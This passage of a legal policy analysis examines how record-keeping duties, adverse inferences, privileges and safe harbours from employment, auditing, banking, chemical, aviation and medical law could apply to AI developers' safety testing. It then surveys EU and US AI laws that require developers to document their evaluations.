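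The Florida rule also depends on a shared standard for what the record should contain. Surgeons know what an operative note should include. If AI developers had no comparable standard, a company could write two vague paragraphs about each evaluation and argue that its records were adequate.

### Interview notes

American employment law can require employers to keep records before anyone has reason to expect a lawsuit. Robert Byrnie, an experienced art teacher, was one of 41 applicants for a part-time job at the public schools in Cromwell, Connecticut. He did not get the job and sued for age and sex discrimination, but the schools had thrown away notes from the selection process. Hogan Lovells' *Spoliation by Oversight* uses his case to warn employers about managers who are not trained in employment law.

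Federal rules required the schools that Byrnie sued for sex discrimination to keep hiring records for two years. According to Public Personnel Law's *Destruction of records that may be relevant in pending litigation* (2011), Judge Pooler wrote for a federal appeals court in 2001 that breaking such a rule could establish the breach of duty Byrnie needed for an adverse inference, meaning an inference that the missing records would have hurt the schools' case. He did not have to show that the schools should have foreseen his lawsuit. The court revived his claim.

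He still had to show that the schools were at fault for the loss and that the notes were relevant. An employer can answer that it lost the records innocently or that they would not have helped the applicant. Even if the judge allows the inference, the jury can decline to draw it.

*Byrnie* has become less useful as records have moved onto computers. The Second Circuit, which also decided *Byrnie*, confirmed in a 2025 case about a missing police video that Rule 37(e) requires proof of intent before a jury may infer that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. A retention rule can still help a plaintiff show that a company should have kept its evaluation logs.

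An older employment rule covers data that employers never collected. Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 told employers to keep figures on how their selection methods affected applicants of each sex and ethnic group. If an employer had no figures and a group was under-represented in its workforce, the agencies could infer that its selection methods had a discriminatory effect. Under such a rule, the New York employers that held no data on applicants' ethnicity could not have treated the lack of data as reassuring.

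### What an auditor must be able to show

American auditing rules specify what a good record contains. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to regulate the auditors of listed companies. Its standard on audit documentation, AS 1215, requires files from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could work out which tests the team ran and when, what the results were, and how the team reached its conclusions. The files must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

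Auditors must include in their files any significant findings that contradict their conclusions, and record disagreements within the team about important matters. An AI developer's equivalent file would contain the failed versions of a safety test and the memo from the engineer who opposed the launch.

The team must complete the file within 14 days of issuing its report, a limit the board reduced from 45 days. After that, nobody may remove anything, and anyone who adds a document must give the date, their name and the reason. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

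If an inspector finds no record of a necessary test, the auditors may still try to prove that they did it, but they need persuasive evidence other than their own recollections. An oral explanation can clarify a written record but is not enough by itself. A firm that cannot prove it did the work risks a fine, and the individuals responsible may lose the right to audit listed companies.

The board originally proposed an explicit presumption that undocumented work had not been done. Accounting firms worried that plaintiffs would use it against them, and the board dropped it in favour of the requirement for persuasive evidence. The standard therefore gives an investor who sues an auditor no automatic presumption, though she can still use a sparse audit file as evidence of a careless audit.

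AS 1215 is probably the closest model for AI evaluations, since both audits and evaluations depend on judgments that an outsider cannot reconstruct from the published result. The comparison is weaker in that auditors follow detailed standards on which tests to run, whereas experts disagree about how to test an AI model for many dangers. A developer could therefore write an excellent record of a poor evaluation, though a competent reader could at least see from it what was wrong.

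### Messages on bankers' own phones

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep their business messages, generally for at least three years. Bankers increasingly broke this rule by discussing business over WhatsApp or text message on their own phones. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage $125 million. Its managing directors had used unapproved channels, including some who were responsible for enforcing the firm's policy against them. The SEC said the missing messages had hampered its other investigations.

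In September 2022, another 16 firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. By the autumn of 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, or very roughly $20 million each. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, also imposed large fines.

The SEC did not have to prove that any message concealed wrongdoing, so a bank could not defend itself by showing that nobody lost money or that its employees were arranging lunch with clients as well as discussing trades. A bank could reduce its penalty by reporting itself and cooperating. Qatalyst Partners, a small investment bank, did both in 2024 and paid no penalty.

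Such a penalty avoids the main weakness of an adverse inference, which works only if an injured person sues and then proves what is missing. A regulator can inspect a company's files before anyone is harmed. But a company may pay a large fine over messages that nobody would have needed.

Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, raised similar objections in the Qatalyst case. They doubted that even a firm trying hard to comply could catch every message, and asked the SEC to reconsider its approach. Another 12 firms settled for $63 million in January 2025, a week before the change of administration, and the campaign then largely stopped. In April 2025 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, asked firms how it should modernise its rules on workplaces and records.

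The American rule covers written messages, so a banker can generally telephone a client without recording the call. European rules have partly closed that gap since 2018 by requiring investment firms to record calls about client orders. An AI law that covered only written evaluation results would similarly give developers a reason to report the worst results in person.

### Allegations and reports about chemicals

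Section 8(c) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires American chemical manufacturers and some processors to keep records of allegations that a chemical has significantly harmed people or the environment, even if the person complaining has no proof. Companies must keep employees' allegations of harm to their own health for 30 years and most others for five. They must show any of these records to the Environmental Protection Agency on request.

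The company does not have to accept or investigate the allegation. But a worker who reports a rash today may be the first of 50, and the pattern will be visible only if the company has kept all their complaints. A similar duty on chatbot developers would help Harris, because earlier complaints about drug advice could show that the developer had already been warned.

Under Section 8(e), a company that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell the agency immediately, which in practice means within 30 days. The company can defend a failure to report by showing that the agency already had the information, or that the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. Fines for breaking these duties can reach nearly $50,000 a day for each violation.

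The agency accused DuPont of withholding findings about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The agency could make its case because DuPont had measured the chemical in the blood of its workers and their children, whereas a company that had never taken the samples would have had no such findings to report.

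Wagner identified this problem with the statute. Recording allegations partly avoids it, because outsiders decide when to complain, but a company can still reduce complaints by making them difficult to submit.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It includes a duty to disclose evidence and several presumptions. No court has yet applied it to a chatbot.

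Suppose Harris lives in Munich and uses a chatbot released after that date. Under Article 9, he must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, which his chat log and medical records should do. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. The court may also require the developer to present the evidence in a form he can understand. The directive's introductory notes mention documents that a company has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A developer might therefore have to summarize its scattered test results, but Article 9 does not require it to run a new test.

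Article 10 normally requires Harris to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. But the court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce, if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm he suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

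Another presumption applies if a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. He may then need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume that the defect or link exists. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with tests showing that the chatbot answers such questions correctly.

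These provisions cover some records that were never created. Withholding a test result can trigger the presumption of a defect, while a developer that never ran the test has no result to withhold. But if product-safety law required the chatbot to log its operation and it did not, Harris could rely on that breach. The directive's introductory notes give missing logging equipment as an example. It is less clear whether a missing pre-release test would count, because a court might treat testing as the company's obligation and not as a safety requirement for the product.

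The presumption for complicated cases can apply even if the developer broke no documentation rule. The companion-chatbot user might persuade a court that the missing research made her case excessively difficult to prove, but she would still need some evidence that the chatbot was likely to be defective or to have harmed her. Even such evidence could be hard to find if the developer has all the data and has never studied it.

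A developer may also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a reaction. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The new directive also distinguishes software from information. Harris would reply that a chatbot generates its answers and that faulty generation is a fault in the software. Courts will have to decide which argument is better.

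### How companies responded

The banking fines provide some of the clearest evidence that record-keeping duties can change behaviour. Morgan Stanley deducted money from employees who had used unapproved channels, in some cases more than $1 million, and many banks bought software to capture text messages. These steps are signs of effort, but they do not show how much business moved to recorded channels, because bankers who still break the rule have reason to hide it.

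In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited chemical companies to search their files for information they should have reported under section 8(e), and capped each company's total fine at $1 million. More than 100 companies took part, and they submitted over 10,000 studies and reports. The scale of the response shows that the duty had worked poorly for the previous 14 years, and that the companies had kept a great deal of unfavourable research without reporting it.

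In employment law, the evidence is mainly lawyers' advice. Shortly after the *Byrnie* ruling, Wiggin and Dana's *Employer’s Failure to Keep Records May Result in Liability or Discrimination* (2001) warned employers that destroying required records could help an applicant prove discrimination. Shipman & Goodwin's *See You in Court* (2021) discusses a hypothetical school board member's inappropriate note about a candidate's "ethnic" hairstyle, which could support a finding of race discrimination. It advises the superintendent to keep the note, citing the two-year rule and *Byrnie*, in which the firm had represented Cromwell. This is the opposite of the advice GM's staff believed they had received about meeting notes, but it doesn't show whether school officials follow it or simply write fewer notes.

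The wage rule has been less successful. More than 60 years after *Mt. Clemens*, Tyson still had no records of how long its workers spent changing. In a brief in that case, AARP (2015), which represents older Americans, argued that many workers were still going unpaid because of poor records. Employers may expect few workers to sue, and paying an approximate sum to those who do can cost less than paying everyone in full. A group of states led by Illinois supported the workers and warned that rewarding employers for missing records would weaken enforcement of many other laws (Illinois et al., 2015). After the workers won, Foley & Lardner urged employers in *Lessons from the Supreme Court* to keep exceptional time records.

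The effect of Germany's medical presumption is harder to isolate. Parliament put it in the Civil Code in 2013, but Uphoff and Hindemith (2016) describe the law as mainly a summary of earlier court decisions, with only marginal improvements for patients. Comparing doctors' files from before and after 2013 would therefore reveal little about the presumption's effect.

Medicine also shows how a duty to document can produce bad records. Wang, Khanna and Najafi examined more than 23,000 progress notes from a San Francisco hospital in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017). In a typical note, doctors and other staff had typed only 18% of the text and copied 46% from elsewhere. The software had imported the other 36%. Fear of lawsuits is only one reason for this. American hospitals also write notes to justify their bills, and the software makes copying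 easy. A doctor reading such a note has to search through repeated material for the relevant information.

An AI developer could fill its files even more easily, since a model can write a plausible report on every test. A rule that judged compliance by the number of documents would encourage this. The auditors' standard is better designed because it requires records that let an experienced outsider follow the work and that include contrary findings.

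Even that standard can tempt people to invent a record after the event. In 2016 the accounting board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, the board's largest penalty at the time, after finding that the firm had issued false audit reports and that staff had altered files before an inspection. Some then lied to investigators about it. The deadline for completing an audit file and the ban on removing anything afterwards did not stop them, but did make the later changes a clear violation.

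## Privileges and safe harbours for firms that test themselves

Wage law and auditing rules penalize missing records. Lawmakers can also make an honest record less dangerous to the company that wrote it. A privilege keeps the record out of court, while a safe harbour usually leaves it open to view but reduces what the company owes. Either could encourage Alder to test its chatbot, but could also cause Harris to lose his case.

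### Testing through lawyers

Developers already have two general protections, attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Attorney-client privilege covers a client's exchanges with a lawyer and, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), can extend to a technical consultant whom the lawyer hires to help her give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A judge can order a party to produce these documents if the other side badly needs them and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere, but will rarely make lawyers reveal their own thinking.

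Neither protects facts. If an Alder engineer emails the drug test's score to the company's lawyer, Alder may be able to withhold the email, but the engineer must still reveal the score if Harris's lawyers ask for it while she is under oath.

A test is most likely to qualify for protection if lawyers order it for a particular dispute. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California protected tests that authors' lawyers had run on ChatGPT before suing. The prompts revealed how the lawyers were thinking about the case, so the authors had to produce only the prompts behind the examples in their complaint. If Harris sued and Alder's lawyers then hired an expert to work out why the chatbot had misled him, Alder could make the same argument.

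Alder's pre-launch test would be much harder to protect, because a company needs to know whether its product works even if nobody sues. When a communication has both legal and business purposes, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks which was primary. The D.C. Circuit's test is easier to meet, because legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes.

The Capital One and Clark Hill rulings on breach reports show how judges separate these purposes. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, for help with incidents like breaches. After a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but with the report going to the lawyers. Capital One first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had classed as a business expense, and later gave the report to about 50 employees,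 four regulators and its accountant. These facts helped persuade the court that the bank would have wanted such a report anyway.

Hackers broke into the law firm Clark Hill in 2017 and took files about a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui. When Guo sued, Clark Hill said it had commissioned two investigations, an ordinary one from eSentire and a privileged one from Duff & Phelps. The judge found no sign that eSentire had produced written findings. The Duff & Phelps report had gone to Clark Hill's leaders, its technical staff and the FBI, and contained pages of security advice. The judge concluded that Clark Hill had wanted cybersecurity expertise, and that a lawyer's involvement did not turn that expertise into legal advice.

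After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations and kept one of them privileged. But payment-card rules required the other anyway, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could see it. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran two investigations for a client, mainly because they thought it unnecessary and too expensive.

Law firms have applied these lessons to AI. They typically advise a client to have its lawyers hire the testers under a new contract, pay them from the legal budget, keep the work separate from routine testing and show the report to few people. DLA Piper sells "legal red teaming", in which its lawyers and data scientists look for ways a client's model could break the law.

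These steps strengthen a claim of privilege but make the test less useful. The engineers who could fix the chatbot may never read the report, and sharing it with an outside evaluator such as METR might waive the privilege. The developer may also lose a defence, because a company that tells a jury about its good results will find it hard to withhold bad ones on the same subject. OpenAI, for example, is relying on its safety tests in *Raine*.

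Some companies have asked courts for a broader privilege that would cover any candid self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect a company's routine safety reviews from before an accident. It explained that companies have good reasons to hold these reviews anyway, including avoiding lawsuits, and would rarely stop because a plaintiff might see the results.

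The breach interviews partly support the court. Privilege rarely covers security work done before a breach, yet almost everyone Schwarcz and colleagues spoke to said that worries about confidentiality had little effect on that work. Pre-release AI testing resembles this work more than it resembles a breach investigation, which weakens the case for a privilege over routine evaluations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an AI evaluation can show that a product is likely to injure its users, and few security audits do.

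### Protections written for testing

Legislatures and regulators have created narrower protections for particular industries. Some keep information secret, and others reduce penalties.

| Protection | What it shields | Main conditions | What others can still obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-lending self-test privilege (1996) | Results and analysis of a lender's test for discrimination | The lender corrects any likely violation | Loan files, and the test's existence, scope and method |
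| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | The reporter's identity, and the reporter from most penalties | A report within ten days of an inadvertent violation that involved no crime or accident | Flight data and the airline's own records |
| Patient-safety work product (2005) | Analysis of medical errors and near misses | The hospital prepares it for a registered patient safety organisation and sends it there | Medical records and other original files |
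| State environmental-audit privileges (from 1993) | A company's audit report | Varies by state, often including prompt correction | Data that the law requires the company to collect or report |
| EPA audit policy (1995) | The company from some or all of a penalty | Disclosure within 21 days, and usually correction within 60 | The audit report, in a private lawsuit |

The fair-lending privilege has the most carefully drawn limits. A bank might send a black tester and a white tester with matching finances to ask for the same loan. If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the bank loses the privilege unless it addresses both the cause and the effects. It also loses the privilege if it cites the results in its own defence. If a court later finds a violation, or the bank admits one, an applicant can use the results to argue for a particular remedy.

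The privilege applies only to a test that produces information the bank could not get from its existing files. A bank could therefore qualify by feeding invented applications into an AI lending model, but not by analysing the model's past decisions. This limit keeps banks from using the privilege to hide ordinary business records, but it also leaves a very useful way of looking for discrimination unprotected.

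The law on patient safety does not require a hospital to correct what it finds. A hospital might also send records to a patient safety organisation to keep them from patients. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors. In 2017 the state's supreme court held that a hospital could not use its patient-safety system to withhold reports that Florida law required it to make.

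The aviation reporting system followed a preventable crash. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them.

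Airlines have separate programmes for employees' reports and flight data. These programmes protect airlines mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration. After a Comair crash in Kentucky killed 49 people in 2006, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege that would have kept the airline's safety reports from the families suing it.

Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege in 1993. It protects a company's audit report unless the report reveals a violation that the company fails to address promptly. The EPA opposed such privileges because they keep information from the public. Its own policy instead lets a company avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through systematic auditing, reports it and corrects it. The agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

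### Whether companies tested or disclosed more

The best evidence comes from environmental audits, and it offers little support for state privilege laws. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that these laws had led companies to audit more or disclose more violations.

Many disclosures under the EPA's policy were trivial. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that companies mostly reported paperwork violations, which were less serious than those the agency found itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken action against them. They later found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance. Leniency seems to work best when a company believes that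 an inspector might find the problem anyway.

Pilots and other aviation workers have sent NASA about two million reports. They would have had little reason to write many of these if the agency could have punished them. But nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so the total is not enough to tell how much of the reporting is due to the protection. Also, the programme protects individuals, who may respond differently from a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit.

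The evidence from hospitals is mixed. The federal health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those thought its analysis had helped prevent harm. The 80% figure reflects the hospitals' own opinions, and other rules also encouraged them to join. No published study appears to have measured whether lenders tested more after 1996.

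### Safe harbours for AI developers

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, includes a safe harbour for testing. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including systems that intentionally encourage suicide or that are developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A violation that a company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. But a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation through testing, including red teaming.

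That provision does not require the defendant to fix or report what it found. A separate provision gives any company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it. Read literally, the testing defence would protect a developer that discovered a violation and continued it. A judge might reject that reading, for example by treating the conduct after discovery as a new violation.

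The defence may rarely matter, because most of the Act's bans depend on intent, such as an intent to encourage suicide, and a company hardly needs a test to discover its own intent. The defence also applies only to the attorney general's claims under the Act, so it would not affect Harris's negligence suit. It does not make test results secret either, since the attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics and its system's known limitations after a complaint.

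California considered much broader protection from liability but dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), by May the immunity had become a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut.

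The bill the governor signed on September 9, 2026 contained neither protection. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by 2028 how to designate expert auditors called independent verification organisations, which developers may choose whether to hire. If a developer is audited to a recognised standard and later sued over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Alder could tell the jury about its audit, and Harris could argue that the audit missed the drug advice. The law doesn't make the audit's findings privileged, so the ordinary rules of discovery apply.

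An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would protect AI developers from liability when weapons such as engineered viruses, or certain conduct by a model acting on its own, harm at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must have followed a published safety protocol, released a summary of its test results, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could redact the protocol and the summary to protect trade secrets.

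OpenAI supported Illinois's SB3444, which critics called unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill went back to the Senate's assignments committee on May 22, 2026, the last action listed in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a different bill that year, which requires outside audits. It gives injured people no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

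SB 3444 has a serious weakness in how it treats testing. The developer writes its own protocol, so it can promise tests that its model is likely to pass. It need not publish a protocol or report for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated. A developer that tests more thoroughly and finds a danger it cannot fully remove risks losing the liability shield, because the finding makes it easier for a plaintiff to prove recklessness.

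The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, ties immunity more closely to disclosure. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish its training data sources, its evaluation methods and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

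Harris asked the chatbot himself, so the RISE Act would not apply to him. If his pharmacist had asked it instead, Alder would have 30 days after discovering a new and material fault in the chatbot's drug advice to update its published documents. If Alder missed the deadline and Harris was later hurt because of the omission, Alder would lose its immunity, which gives it a strong reason to disclose a known fault. But the 30 days begin only when Alder discovers the fault, so a developer that stops testing after launch may never have to update anything. The bill also requires the developer to describe its evaluation methods as rigorously as its peers do, which would give it some reason to test before launch.

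Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors or later action, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Other federal proposals differ on whom to protect. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a 2026 draft that would require audits of large developers and shield the auditors from liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since proposed making it easier to sue developers.

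### Secrecy for the investigation, disclosure of the facts

A protection strong enough to reassure a developer's lawyers may also hide evidence that an injured person needs. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), which draws on the US federal agency's consultation on AI accountability, reports that some respondents doubted whether AI companies should have safe harbours at all. One, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. Respondents were more supportive of protecting independent researchers who test other people's models.

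Schwarcz and colleagues try to avoid this problem by separating a company's investigation from the facts it must reveal. They propose a privilege that would begin with a security breach, whether or not the company has hired a lawyer. It would cover discussions among the company's technical staff, and the company could share its findings with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing protection. It would not cover security work done before the breach, because they think plaintiffs and regulators need to see that work.

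They would also consider a new rule of evidence based on Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which prevents a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was careless. Rule 407 would probably already protect Alder if it corrected its chatbot after Harris fell ill. But an investigator's report may list improvements that the company never made, and those might fall outside such a rule, whereas the proposed privilege would cover the whole report.

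In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts about every severe breach. A 2022 federal law already requires some businesses, such as banks and power companies, to tell the government which weaknesses the hackers exploited and which defences were in place. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest extending such duties to other companies. They acknowledge that a company writing its own account can leave out any analysis it did not run. Their more ambitious version would therefore require someone independent to collect server logs, disk copies and other raw evidence, which plaintiffs could obtain in discovery.

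For a chatbot, this would mean preserving the injured user's conversation, the version of the model that produced it and the safeguards operating at the time. Harris's lawyers would get all of that, while Alder's engineers could write frankly to each other about what had gone wrong.

### Releasing a model after a bad test

Suppose Alder finds the hazard before launch, records it under a privilege and releases the chatbot anyway. As in the earlier example, the hazard will do $500 million of harm, the best available fix costs $60 million and halves the harm, and users win 20% of the time if they cannot see the record. If they can see it, and the jury treats it as notice of the hazard, they win 50% of the time against a company that made the fix and 80% of the time against one that did nothing.

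| Rule | Expected cost of releasing unchanged | Expected cost of fixing, then releasing |
|---|---|---|
| No privilege | $400m | $185m |
| Privilege with no conditions | $100m | $110m |
| Privilege only for a company that makes the fix | $400m | $110m |

With no privilege, Alder saves $215 million by fixing the chatbot. With an unconditional privilege, it saves $10 million by doing nothing, and its users suffer another $250 million of harm. A privilege that depends on corrective action makes fixing the chatbot cheaper again and lets Alder record its findings frankly.

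Even the conditional privilege does not give Alder enough reason to run the test. If the chance of a hazard is 20% and Alder never looks, its expected liability is $20 million, as before. If it spends $10 million on the test and makes the fix when necessary, its expected cost is

$10m + 20% × $110m = $32m.

The privilege removes the risk of writing the result down, but Alder still has to pay for the test and the fix. The incentive to test would have to come from a legal duty to do so, or from giving users of untested products a better chance of recovering damages.

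Under a rule like the fair-lending privilege, Alder would lose protection by releasing the chatbot unchanged. Under the EPA's approach, it would get no reduction in its penalty. A rule like the one for patient safety would be the worst for Harris, because Alder could send its analysis to a protected body, leave the chatbot unchanged and keep the analysis from him. Attorney-client privilege also doesn't require a firm to fix the problems it finds, but it would be unlikely to cover a routine pre-launch test. A judge can also remove it under the crime-fraud exception, as one did in the Meta research dispute.

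The immunity in the Illinois bill and the federal RISE Act would not cover recklessness, and releasing a chatbot with a known and serious hazard might well be reckless. But plaintiffs would need evidence of what Alder knew. The RISE Act would do more to provide it, because developers would have to publish known failures to get immunity. The Illinois bill would require only a summary of the results, with redactions.

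Under the proposal by Schwarcz and colleagues, Harris could obtain the pre-launch result because the privilege would begin only after something had gone wrong. The proposal would help him less if Alder discovered the hazard after launch. Suppose an earlier patient falls ill in April, Alder's engineers trace the cause to the chatbot's drug advice, and the company changes nothing before Harris asks the same question in June. Because the privilege does not require corrective action, Alder could apparently withhold the April investigation from him too. The mandatory disclosures might reveal the first patient's conversation and that Alder had not changed its safeguards, but they might not reveal that its engineers had found the cause. Adding the fair-lending condition would let Harris see the April report unless Alder had acted on it.

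## What current AI laws require developers to record and keep

A statute could give Alder a reason to run a test, whereas a privilege can only make the resulting record safer to keep. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Colorado have passed laws that require AI developers to record certain information, and the White House has obtained voluntary commitments from six companies. Legislators have since postponed or cut back several of the duties, in most cases before a developer had to comply.

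A record is most useful to an outsider if the company had to create it, made it detailed enough to check, and still has it when someone entitled to see it asks. The table shows how far each regime ensured this in early December 2026, and what a company risks if the record is missing.

| Regime | Must the developer create a record? | In what detail? | Kept for how long? | Who may see it? | Penalty if it is missing |
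|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, a technical file and automatic logs | Test methods, with signed and dated reports | File ten years, logs at least six months | Regulators and certifiers | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes, except for many open models | Design choices, data origins, testing and results | Ten years, for developers based outside the EU | Regulators, on request | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
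| EU, models with "systemic risk" | Yes, and it must run the tests | Evaluation methods, results and red teaming | Ten years under the Code of Practice | Regulators | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
| EU, training-data summary | Yes | Main datasets and websites | No stated period | Everyone | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and reports | Summaries of assessments | Five years, for redacted passages only | Everyone, though some reports go only to the state | Up to $1m per violation |
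| California, AB 2013 | A training-data summary | High-level, on 12 topics | No stated period | Everyone | None stated in the law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework and reports | Summaries of assessments | Five years, for redacted passages only | Everyone, though some reports go only to the state | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Yes, for systems used in important decisions | Uses, types of training data, known limits | Three years | Deployers and the attorney general | Consumer-protection penalties |
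| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on standards due January 31, 2027 | Depends on the standards | Outside auditors | None in statute |

### Europe's postponed files

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its most detailed recordkeeping duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that keeps a product such as a medical device safe. Before selling one, a company must prepare a technical file that includes test reports, signed and dated by the people responsible, and it must keep that file for ten years. The system must also log its own operation, and the company must keep those logs for at least six months.

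A rejected applicant cannot yet benefit from any of this. A law that came into force on July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due to begin six days later. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's official explanation is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

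Systems on the market before the deadline will be exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and does not change the design could keep selling it without the technical file. Software intended for public authorities is an exception and must comply by August 2030. Few software companies go long without changing a product, but the rule gives them a reason to describe an update as minor.

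For systems that the AI Office (part of the European Commission) supervises, the Omnibus gives the Office five years from an infringement to act, but the company may delete its logs after six months. The Office can order a company to keep more, but it has to suspect an infringement before the logs are deleted.

### What general-purpose developers must write down

Harris's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk unless Alder sold it for a medical purpose. The model behind it would fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them largely unchanged. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

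The current text of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to draw up technical documentation covering how they trained and tested a model and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and give it to regulators on request. Developers that release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the required documentation. They include where the training data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and the key design choices "including the rationale and assumptions made". However, the list for ordinary models does not describe what a record of an evaluation should contain. Only developers of models with systemic risk must describe their evaluation criteria, metrics and results in detail. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk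 if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 53 does not specify how long a developer must keep the documentation. Another article requires developers based outside the EU, including the big American ones, to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

Regulators must treat what they receive as confidential, so Harris could not get Alder's file just by asking the AI Office. He would have to seek it through a court, for instance under the new product liability rules. The duty could still help him by ensuring that the file exists.

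Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers list the main public datasets they used and, for content taken from the web, the top 10% of domain names by the amount collected. Small companies can list fewer. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had copied a lot from its website, but not which articles. Developers of older models may leave gaps if they explain that the information is no longer available or would be disproportionately hard to recover. This is fair to companies that had no duty to keep such records, but it also excuses companies that avoided keeping them.

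### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail on models with systemic risk comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant companies have signed. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

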